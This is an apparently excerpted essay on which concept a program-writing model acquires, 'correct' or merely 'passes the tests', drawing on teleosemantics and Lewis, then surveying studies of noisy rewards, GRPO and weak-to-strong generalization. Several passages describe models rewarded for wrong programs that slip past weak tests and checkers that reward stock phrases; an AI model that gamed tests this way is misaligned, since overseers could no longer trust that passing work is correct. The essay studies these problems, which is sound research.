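Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that electrodes can trigger a brain state whether or not dogs do, which breaks the second condition. Researchers routinely do the same in language models by editing the numbers in a layer. A deeper objection is that the dependence itself needs explaining. The natural explanation of why foxes trigger the state only because dogs do is that the state already means *dog* and foxes look like dogs, but this assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to supply.

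### What a state was selected to do

A salivary gland has the function of secreting saliva even if it secretes none. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual explanation, that a trait's function is the effect that explains why evolution recently selected traits of that type. Teleosemantic theories use such functions to explain how error is possible, because a state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so.

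But selection favours a whole chain of effects. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it, which helped it survive. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander pick out different links in this chain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes.

For Millikan, the state's meaning depends on the mechanism that uses it, here the one that fires the tongue, whose function is to provide food. The state means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when that mechanism succeeded in the way that led to its survival. It had to correspond to food, so it means *frog food*, and the frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

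Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since animals look for food even though they can't see nutritional value.

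Millikan's theory most naturally implies that the program-writing model's concept is *passes the tests*. Passing the tests earned the reward that strengthened the model's habit of submitting, so this proxy plays the role that food played in keeping frogs alive. Most programs that passed did so because they were correct, but incorrect programs that passed strengthened the habit just as much.

Neander looks instead at what the detecting system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to nutritional value as such, so evolution cannot have selected them for doing so. The state therefore means *small dark moving thing*. The frog also responds to the light the object reflects, but evolution favoured that response as a means of responding to the object and not the reverse, so the state does not mean *pattern of light*. Neander argues that scientists who explain frog vision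 need this kind of content. The drawback is that, on this account, a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. It would be mistaken if it snapped at something large and looming, as frogs with brain damage do.

A model that writes programs usually reads the task and its own code, while the tests run elsewhere. If its submit state responds only to familiar layout and phrasing, then on Neander's approach the state's content is *looks conventional*. If the network works out what a program would do, the content could be closer to *correct*, though perhaps only for the kinds of input that affected its reward. Researchers can investigate which of these the network does. But Neander proposed her theory for perception, and it may not extend to judging code.

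These theories also depend on which selection process counts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that a theory based only on evolutionary history will be hard to apply to machine-learning systems, so training has to take evolution's place. But developers also select among trained models, and a developer who discards models whose programs fail in real use selects for something closer to correctness.

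Because historical theories make a state's meaning depend on its history, two identical networks could differ in meaning. Suppose one developer trains a model on weak tests and another uses a perfect audit, and by coincidence the two networks end up with identical parameters. One submit state could mean *passes the tests* and the other *correct*, although the two models will submit the same programs on every task. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of Davidson that forms by accident, raises the same difficulty, since on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs. Some defenders reply that intuitions about such cases are mistaken, while others define function without history. Either way, a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour needs to know more than its historical content.

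### Lewis and natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looks to the candidate meanings, not the learner, to settle which concept the learner has. He argues that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which on Lewis's view is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis holds that when a person's behaviour fits two interpretations equally well, the one with the more natural content is correct.

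Lewis first shows that fit alone does not determine which interpretation of a person is correct. On his account, an interpretation assigns her a probability and a desirability for each way the world might be. It fits if those probabilities and desirabilities make her behaviour reasonable whatever evidence she receives. Suppose her evidence and behaviour are the same in two possible worlds. In one, programs that pass every check also work on inputs nobody tries, and in the other they fail on all of those inputs. Swapping the probabilities and desirabilities of the two worlds leaves the fit unchanged. An observer can therefore turn a sensible interpretation into a perverse one, much as Armstrong and Mindermann later did with goals and planners.

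Naturalness also gives Lewis an answer to Kripke. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". The woman therefore means addition by default, and no further fact about her has to favour it. She could still mean quaddition, but only if she thought or did something that made addition a poor fit. For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes it true that someone has a concept, so Kripke's reply about simplicity does not apply to his view. He is not predicting which concepts people will learn, which is closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture about what different learners converge on.

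His theory does not clearly settle which concept the frog has. *Fly* is a biological kind, which counts in its favour, but *small dark moving thing* better fits the behaviour of a frog that also snaps at pellets.

For the model, it is far from clear that the default favours the target, because correctness may not be a more natural property, in Lewis's sense, than passing the tests. One reason to think it is more natural is that "meets the description on every input" treats all inputs alike, whereas "passes these tests" singles out a few. A program that returns stored answers on the tested inputs and 5 on all others would pass, yet it computes something very like quaddition. But what counts as meeting a description depends on what its author meant, including unstated assumptions about which inputs are allowed. That is hardly a natural property, whereas passing the tests is at least precisely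 defined.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between natural and unnatural properties and regard it as a projection of human interests onto the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. Lewis's 1983 paper applies naturalness mainly to thought. Later writers credit him with the same view about the meanings of words, but *Against Magnetism* (2013) finds no evidence that he held it and argues that his account of language gives reasons against it.

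### Naming by samples

Words raise a similar problem. Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that people can fix what "gold" refers to using samples. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word then applies to everything with the same internal structure as the samples. Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones, even if they know little about gold.

But any sample belongs to many kinds. Someone who points at an echidna and names it is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because something has to make it true that the speaker named the creature as an echidna. They answer that the speaker must also have some description of the kind in mind. But that description needs a meaning too, so Kripke's sceptic can ask what gives it that meaning.

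A rewarded program is likewise an example of a correct program, a program that passes the tests, and a conventional program, and the reward does not specify which of these kinds is being rewarded. The task description could specify this, but only to a model that already understands the description.

Borrowed reference also means that a model's words can refer to one property while its choices follow another. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses *externalism*, the view that what a person's words mean depends on the environment and other speakers as well as on what happens inside that person. If externalism also holds for language models, a model trained on human writing could refer to correctness when it uses the word "correct", even while its submit state follows the tests.

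### What the reward detected and what it was meant to detect

The accounts disagree about whether a model that submits ChatGPT's sorting program has misjudged it. The table assumes that training sometimes rewarded wrong programs.

| Account | Frog's state | Has the model misjudged the sorting program? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, learning period | no verdict | unsettled, because training would have rewarded the program |
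| Fodor, asymmetric dependence | small dark moving thing | yes, if it submits the program only because it takes it for correct |
| Millikan | frog food | no, because the program passes |
| Neander | small dark moving thing | no, if its state was selected to respond to conventional code |
| Lewis | unclear | yes, if correctness is the more natural property and fits its behaviour as well |

Unlike a frog, a program-writing model has a designer, whose purposes might also help determine which concept it has. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows a system's functions to come either from design or from a process that stabilised its behaviour, such as learning. These sources can conflict in the model, since the developer designed it to write correct programs, while training stabilised its tendency to write programs that pass the tests.

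*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) answers a closely related question by looking at what drove the changes to the network. It argues that in pretraining this was the probability of the next word, so a model that has only been pretrained has the function of predicting words. Later training on people's ratings can give a model the function of producing appropriate and true answers, because the appropriateness of its answers influences the ratings and so shapes the model.

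By this standard, there is some reason to think correctness is part of what the program-writing model learned, since most rewarded programs passed because they were correct. But there is stronger reason to think the model learned passing, which also explains why wrong programs were rewarded. Human ratings have the same weakness. In Dragan's restaurant example, the user rated only what she could see.

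Identifying the model's concept by what the reward detected seems better for explaining behaviour than identifying it by what the developer intended. An intention that never affected a reward or any other part of training cannot explain what the model does. The intention still matters for judging the result, because the developer can call the sorting program a failure whichever concept the model has.

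There may also be no exact answer to which concept a learner has. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that existing informational and teleological theories don't pick out content as fine-grained as people usually assume. Daniel Dennett considers such indeterminacy harmless in cases like the frog's. If content is also indeterminate in a model whose training never separated the target from the proxy, the model's response to the first wrong program that passes may not reveal which concept it had all along. The reward or correction that follows could instead determine which concept it has from then on.

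## How learners see through random errors

A wrong program can pass its tests for two reasons. If the tests have a gap, as they did for ChatGPT's sorting program, the same program will earn a reward every time. If a faulty test machine passed the program by chance, the program will usually fail the next time, while a correct program will usually pass. With enough verdicts, a model can therefore learn to tell correct programs from wrong ones even when the machine's verdicts are often wrong.

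### Flipped labels

In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird calculated how many examples a supervised learner needs to overcome random label errors. In their model, examples are drawn at random, and each label has the same probability η of being flipped. The learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

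The right rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which are a share η of the total. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with the unflipped labels on those cases and with the flipped labels on all the others. It therefore disagrees with a share d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η of all labels, which simplifies to η + d(1 − 2η). This is more than η whenever η is below one half. For example, if 30 per cent of labels are flipped, the right rule disagrees with 30 per cent of all labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases disagrees with 34 per cent.

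The learner needs many labels to detect a difference of four points reliably. Angluin and Laird prove that this number is enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With that many labels, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen rule is wrong on less than a share ε of cases. The eight-case example has 256 rules about programs. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a learner that knew every label was right would need about 85 labels, because it could eliminate a rule after a single mismatch. When some labels are flipped, the learner has to judge each rule by its whole record. The formula gives about 11,500 labels when 30 per cent are flipped, 46,000 at 40 per cent and 185,000 at 45 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information, so no number of them is enough.

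The guarantee requires the flips to be independent of the case being labeled. If the tests pass most wrong sorting programs but reject most other wrong programs, the overall error rate can be low while most labels on sorting programs are wrong, and more labels from these tests will reinforce the mistake. Averaging also can't give the learner more information than perfect labels would. If training contains only the four kinds of program on which correctness and passing agree, the same 16 rules remain tied, because each disagrees with all the flipped labels and no others.

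Even when the labels are sufficient, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them may take too long. Angluin and Laird showed that there is probably no fast general method for doing this, even among rules that only join features with "and". They did find fast methods for learning some kinds of rule without minimising disagreements.

### From labels to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the checker's verdict is a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose it wrongly accepts an incorrect response with probability p and wrongly rejects a correct one with probability q. A correct response then earns 1 − q on average, and an incorrect one earns p. The gap between them is

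J = (1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q.

This is *Youden's index* (J), the rate at which the checker accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0.

If p and q are both 0.3, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7 and incorrect ones receive 0.3, so J is 0.4. Suppose the model writes ten programs for a task and two are correct. On average, the checker rewards 1.4 of the correct programs and 2.4 of the wrong ones, so about 63 per cent of the rewards go to wrong programs. But the average reward across all ten is 0.38, which is below the average for correct programs and above the average for wrong ones. A training method that reinforces above-average responses therefore still makes correct programs more likely.

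This comparison can succeed where counting labels would fail. If the checker never accepts a wrong program but rejects 70 per cent of correct ones, the rule that disagrees with the fewest of its verdicts is to reject every program. But J is still 0.3, and the checker rewards only correct programs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gap and uses it to correct the rewards. If a trainer knows p and q, subtracting p from each reward and dividing by J gives the right reward on average. With both rates at 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.75 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.75, so correct responses average exactly 1 and incorrect ones 0. But the corrected rewards get further apart as J shrinks, which makes training less stable. The correction also has no effect if the training method later rescales the rewards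 within each group of responses, because rescaling removes any constant shift or stretch.

The derivation assumes that p and q are the same for every response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of real checkers. For example, a language model used as a checker is more likely to approve an answer that opens with a stock phrase. A checker can therefore have a high J on average and still reward one recognisable kind of wrong answer nearly every time. This is an *exploitable error* if the learner can produce that kind of answer often enough.

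### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rate or Fate?* whether random errors only slow training or can change its outcome. They analyse *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method in which the model writes several responses to each task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes responses with positive results more likely.

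Let w be the probability that the model answers a given task wrongly. In the simplest version of their analysis, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −k (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where k is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If J is zero, the model drifts with no overall direction. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a correct answer to a task cannot learn to, even with a perfect checker.

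To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks, with eight programs per task. They flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 separate validation tasks at the first attempt. The results after 1,410 training steps were as follows.

| Wrong programs accepted (p) | Correct programs rejected (q) | J | Solved at first attempt |
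|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, and a checker only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Some of that loss may have come from the length limit, because programs that exceeded it automatically received no reward. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning has less support. None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended with more training.

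Gupta and Joshi also analyze a case in which noise does change the outcome. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which these experiments left out. With the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the reward signal, so the model improves less. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty in which random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, although the study's unusual training settings may explain part of the loss.

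The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances harm learning more than false rejections do. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the part they cite predicts the opposite. They calculate that, late in training, errors fall in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does, where t is the training time. This calculation favours the run with false acceptances, but that run did worse.

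The equation for w offers a better explanation. Learning speed depends on J divided by σ, and the two checkers differ in σ. At the starting success rate of 12.8 per cent, σ is about 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections. This estimate is rough because the equation describes a single task and success rates vary between tasks. The advantage disappears when half the answers are correct and reverses beyond that. Even the best model in the experiment solved only a fifth of the tasks, so the result may not hold for a model that usually succeeds.

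### How much noise models tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python exercises with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time an exercise came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for all of the model's programs on it. They scored the trained model on 90 other exercises, mainly by the share of tests its programs passed.

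The score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point of that at flip rates up to 20 per cent, was two points lower at 30 per cent, and was substantially lower at 40 per cent and above. The differences at flip rates up to 30 per cent are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval at 20 per cent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group does limited harm because it exactly reverses the update. With a flip rate of 30 per cent, 70 per cent of updates push in the right direction and 30 per cent push equally hard in the wrong one, leaving 40 per cent of the original push on average. This fraction equals J, since p and q are both 0.3.

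Flipping the results of single programs lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-program flips, against 0.900 without noise. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The difference is probably due to how GRPO rescales rewards. If all eight programs in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so training is unaffected. If only one is flipped, its reward falls 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average, and training strongly discourages a correct program. Flip rate and J are therefore not enough to predict how much noise lowers scores, even when every flip is random.

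In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) expected the reverse. They argue that flipping single responses would only slow training, so they flipped all the responses to a question together. The disagreement may arise because their training method uses a separate network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing responses within a group.

Before training on 57,000 mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 5 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark. Its best score was 75.85 per cent with accurate rewards and 72.02 per cent with the rewards for 40 per cent of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2. Training collapsed when the rewards for 50 per cent of questions were flipped.

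Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The small loss at 40 per cent therefore does not show that it learned mathematics from the few points of signal that remained. In another experiment, they ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that". Its score reached 70.21 per cent, then fell as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Reward accuracy still mattered to some extent, because training failed when the flips were completely random.

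Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less error. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in the same study when 30 per cent of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it could already do the task. The equation for w doesn't include this prior ability. It counts answers only as right or wrong, but a strong model's wrong answers may contain mostly sound reasoning, in which case rewarding them does less harm.

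Repeating the same error is different from making a new one each time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the model was rewarded for the same wrong answer each time it met the question. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new questions, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers. Qwen models improved on new questions even when nearly all the training answers were wrong. This was probably because of what they already knew, since some models improve even with purely random rewards.

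A learned judge's errors are unlikely to be random either. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, in one run each. The smaller judge was less accurate, but its mistakes may also have followed a different pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Lv and colleagues had a similar difficulty with open-ended questions. Qwen learned about as well from a reward model that was 75 per cent accurate as from one that was 85 per cent accurate, and clearly worse from one that was 65 per cent accurate. But the least accurate model also gave scores that were bunched together, which by itself weakens the signal.

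### People who outdid their examples

Random errors can also be in the examples themselves, with no checker involved. Michael Posner and Steven Keele studied this in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). They made three prototype patterns of nine dots each and created distorted versions by moving each dot a random distance. In one experiment, people learned to sort twelve distorted patterns, four from each prototype, into three groups without seeing the prototypes.

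Posner and Keele then tested them on old and new patterns. People correctly sorted about 87 per cent of the patterns they had studied and about 85 per cent of the prototypes from which those patterns were made, though they had never seen the prototypes. They sorted only about two-thirds of the new distortions correctly.

Posner and Keele moved the dots at random, so a dot that was too far left in one example was too far right in another, and its average position was close to the original. If they had moved the same dot to the left in every example, the average would have been wrong and people would presumably have learned a shifted pattern.

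It is less certain that they formed an idea of the prototype. Douglas Hintzman showed in 1986 that a memory model that stores only individual examples can produce similar results. The model compares a new pattern with all the stored ones, and it classifies the prototype well because the prototype is fairly close to every example in its group. People could have averaged the examples while they studied or only when they saw the test pattern, and we cannot tell which from their answers in this experiment.

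In *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (2004), Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport report a comparable effect in a child's first language. Simon was a deaf boy whose deaf parents had not begun to learn American Sign Language until their teens. They made many mistakes, as late learners often do, and were Simon's only source of the language. When he was seven, Singleton and Newport asked him and his parents to describe short films of moving objects. This requires verbs built from several meaningful parts, such as the path of the movement and the shape of the hand. They compared Simon with eight deaf children whose parents had signed from birth.

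For the parts of the verb that express movement, Simon's parents used the correct form roughly 70 per cent of the time. Simon used it nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the other children. His parents' mistakes were inconsistent, so the correct form was usually the one he saw most often. He did less well on hand shapes, where his parents were less accurate. This evidence comes from a single child, but it fits the idea that a learner can correct errors only where the right form is still the most common.

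A learner who knows which form is most common could still copy the inconsistency. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) taught people an artificial language in which a small grammatical word appeared unpredictably. Adults tended to use the word about as often as they had heard it, while children were more likely to settle on a consistent pattern. Simon's success therefore depended on both his tendency to regularise and the kind of mistakes his parents made.

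### Chess models stronger than their teachers

Developers can control this tendency directly in a language model. A model trained to imitate people learns how likely each possible next step is, and a setting called *temperature* determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option in proportion to its estimated probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one.

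Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this to train chess models that play better than the people they imitate. They drew on a collection of about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to predict the text of a game's record, with no access to a board, the rules or any assessment of a move. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

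At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above the best player in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that exactly imitates a mixture of players cannot outperform the best of them, because it earns the average of their results. At a low temperature, however, the model favours the move that the most players would choose. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position and the rest divide equally among six different mistakes. An exact imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while a model at a very low temperature plays it almost always, because only 10 per cent of players make each mistake. The same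 would work with a single player, as long as that player made mistakes at random.

In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. These results are consistent with most of the benefit coming from avoiding occasional blunders at important moments.

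The errors that averaged out were ones that different players made in different ways. A vote can't remove a mistake that most players share. If 60 per cent of them fall for the same trap, a model at a low temperature will fall for it nearly every time, more often than an exact imitator would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model failed to improve on its players. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but adding random mistakes to a 2000 player's game does not produce something like a 1500 player. In support, they found that players' choices varied less in the higher-rated collections, though they could measure this only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find moves that none of its teachers could.

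## When a student outperforms the model that labelled its data

The chess models in the previous section learned from many players, whose mistakes partly cancelled out. When a single trained model labels the data, many of the errors are systematic, because a model that mislabels a case will usually mislabel it again, along with similar cases. A student that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce all of these errors. In practice, though, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker model, which is known as *weak-to-strong generalization*.

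### The 2023 experiments

A team at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design that most later work follows. They wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. Each experiment compared three models:

- The teacher was a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels. It then labelled a separate set of cases.
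- The student was a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the teacher's labels.
- The ceiling was the same large model, fine-tuned on true labels.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or one half. This fraction is zero if the student only matches its teacher, and negative if it does worse.

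This measure does not show how many of the teacher's errors the student copied. If the teacher answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and the student answers 75 correctly, the student may have corrected 15 of the teacher's 40 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and made ten new ones. The student agrees with the teacher on 85 questions in the first case and 65 in the second, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement.

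The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, science and ethics, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Some of those students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training a chain of models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but made little or no difference elsewhere.

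Students did worst at reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This task is the closest to how developers train chatbots on human ratings, and Burns and colleagues concluded that such training would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

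They also tried changing the training so that the student could disagree with its teacher. Their *confidence loss* replaces each of the teacher's labels with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student leans towards "no", which counts as 0. With equal weights, the new training label is 0.3, which favours "no". The student's weight started at zero and rose early in training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

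With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the yes/no tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It slightly hurt smaller students. It also used some extra information, because the rounding threshold made exactly half of the student's answers "yes", which matched the balance of the true labels. In most settings, though, this adjustment had little effect.

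### When students copy the teacher's errors

Students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the yes/no tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required true labels.

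Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. Training with the confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it was trained on.

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. In one experiment, teacher and student were simple classifiers of science questions, but the teacher could use only some of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly, and it scored little better than the teacher. When they flipped true labels at random to give the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. In another experiment, they put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned those errors much faster than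 they learned a real teacher's errors.

In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence stating the teacher's answer. The average gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now predict them simply by copying the stated answer.

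A student can also perform poorly because its internal representations are not yet organised around the task. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of conversations and candidate replies, both good and bad, before it saw any preference labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training.

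Their explanation is that training on relevant text makes the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, so a few flawed labels are enough to pick them out. They cite earlier work in which a model trained only to predict online reviews developed a clear internal signal for whether a review was favourable. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, so the extra text could have contained information that a weak teacher lacks.

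A student's answers can also understate what it has learned. On a selection of the yes/no tasks, a probe trained on true labels read the correct answer from the original large model's hidden states 72 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read. A new probe was then right 78 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than the student's own answers. When the model was fine-tuned on true labels instead, the probe was right 82 per cent of the time.

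### Why a student can correct systematic errors

Two theories explain how a student can outperform its teacher even if the teacher's errors aren't random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) presents the first, and gives the example of a crude teacher that labels a film review "positive" if it contains "incredible", "negative" if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label.

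This teacher would label "an incredible waste of time" positive and "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that treats the two phrases as near-synonyms will tend to give both the same label, which means differing from the teacher on one of them. If most reviews of this kind have correct labels, the student fits the labels best by calling them all negative, which corrects the teacher's mistake. It will then also call "a complete waste of time" negative, even though the teacher labelled no reviews containing that phrase.

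Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition called *expansion*. Each case has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The condition applies to every sufficiently large group of wrongly labelled cases on which the student might repeat the error. The share of correctly labelled cases that are neighbours of the group must be at least a certain multiple, c, of the group's share of the wrongly labelled cases.

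For example, suppose that a teacher labels 1,000 negative reviews and gets 200 wrong, and that c is 1. If a student repeats 20 of those errors, or 10 per cent, the neighbours of those 20 reviews include more than 10 per cent of the 800 correctly labelled reviews, which is more than 80. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, it gets those wrong too. Repeating the 20 errors avoids 20 disagreements with the labels but causes more than 80 others, so training favours correcting the errors. The same applies to unlabelled cases, because a student that gets them wrong will also get their labelled neighbours wrong.

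The theory assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of the labelled cases in each class, and that its errors have enough correctly labelled neighbours. It also assumes that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that only counts words fails this condition. It can give all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible", match the teacher perfectly and learn nothing about other reviews.

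With a weak set of tests, the assumption about neighbours is the most likely to fail. If the tests pass nearly every sorting program that ends by converting its list to a set, as ChatGPT's did, then the programs most like a mislabelled one are also mislabelled, and the student has no correct labels nearby to learn from. Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, and they found evidence of it in real data, but they describe their experiments as limited.

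The second theory, which Moses Charikar and colleagues published in 2024, applies when models predict numbers and are scored by squared error. Under this theory, a student outperforms its teacher by the amount it fails to fit the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) restates the simplest case in geometric terms.

Treat the target, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions as points in space, where squared distance is average squared error. The student can reach only the points on a certain plane, which includes the target. Training moves it to the point on the plane closest to the teacher. The target, student and teacher then form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem

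teacher's error = student's error + misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is 1.

This theory makes no assumption about how often the teacher is wrong. The student removes whatever part of the teacher's error it cannot represent, and inherits the rest. Measuring the misfit requires no true labels, which makes the result attractive in practice. But the equation holds only if the student can represent the target exactly and training finds the closest fit.

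### Which errors remain

Li and Cai give an example in which the student cannot fully represent the target. The teacher's labels and the resulting student's predictions are the same in two possible worlds, but the target differs. The student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's in the first world and 3 lower in the second, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds.

The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because a student can filter out one teacher's large errors and copy another's small errors in full. In another example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student does worse with the set whose largest errors are of a kind it can represent.

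Taken literally, this geometry implies that a student able to represent anything would copy all its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and so would not outperform it. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied less. Their students trained only briefly, however, and what a model learns first may matter more than what it could eventually represent.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies this in a simple image-like task. Some images contain an easy clue, some a hard one and some both. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be the easy clue and the tail the hard one. The teacher can use only the easy clue, so it guesses when an image contains only the hard one. But it correctly labels images that contain both, and the student can learn the hard clue from these too.

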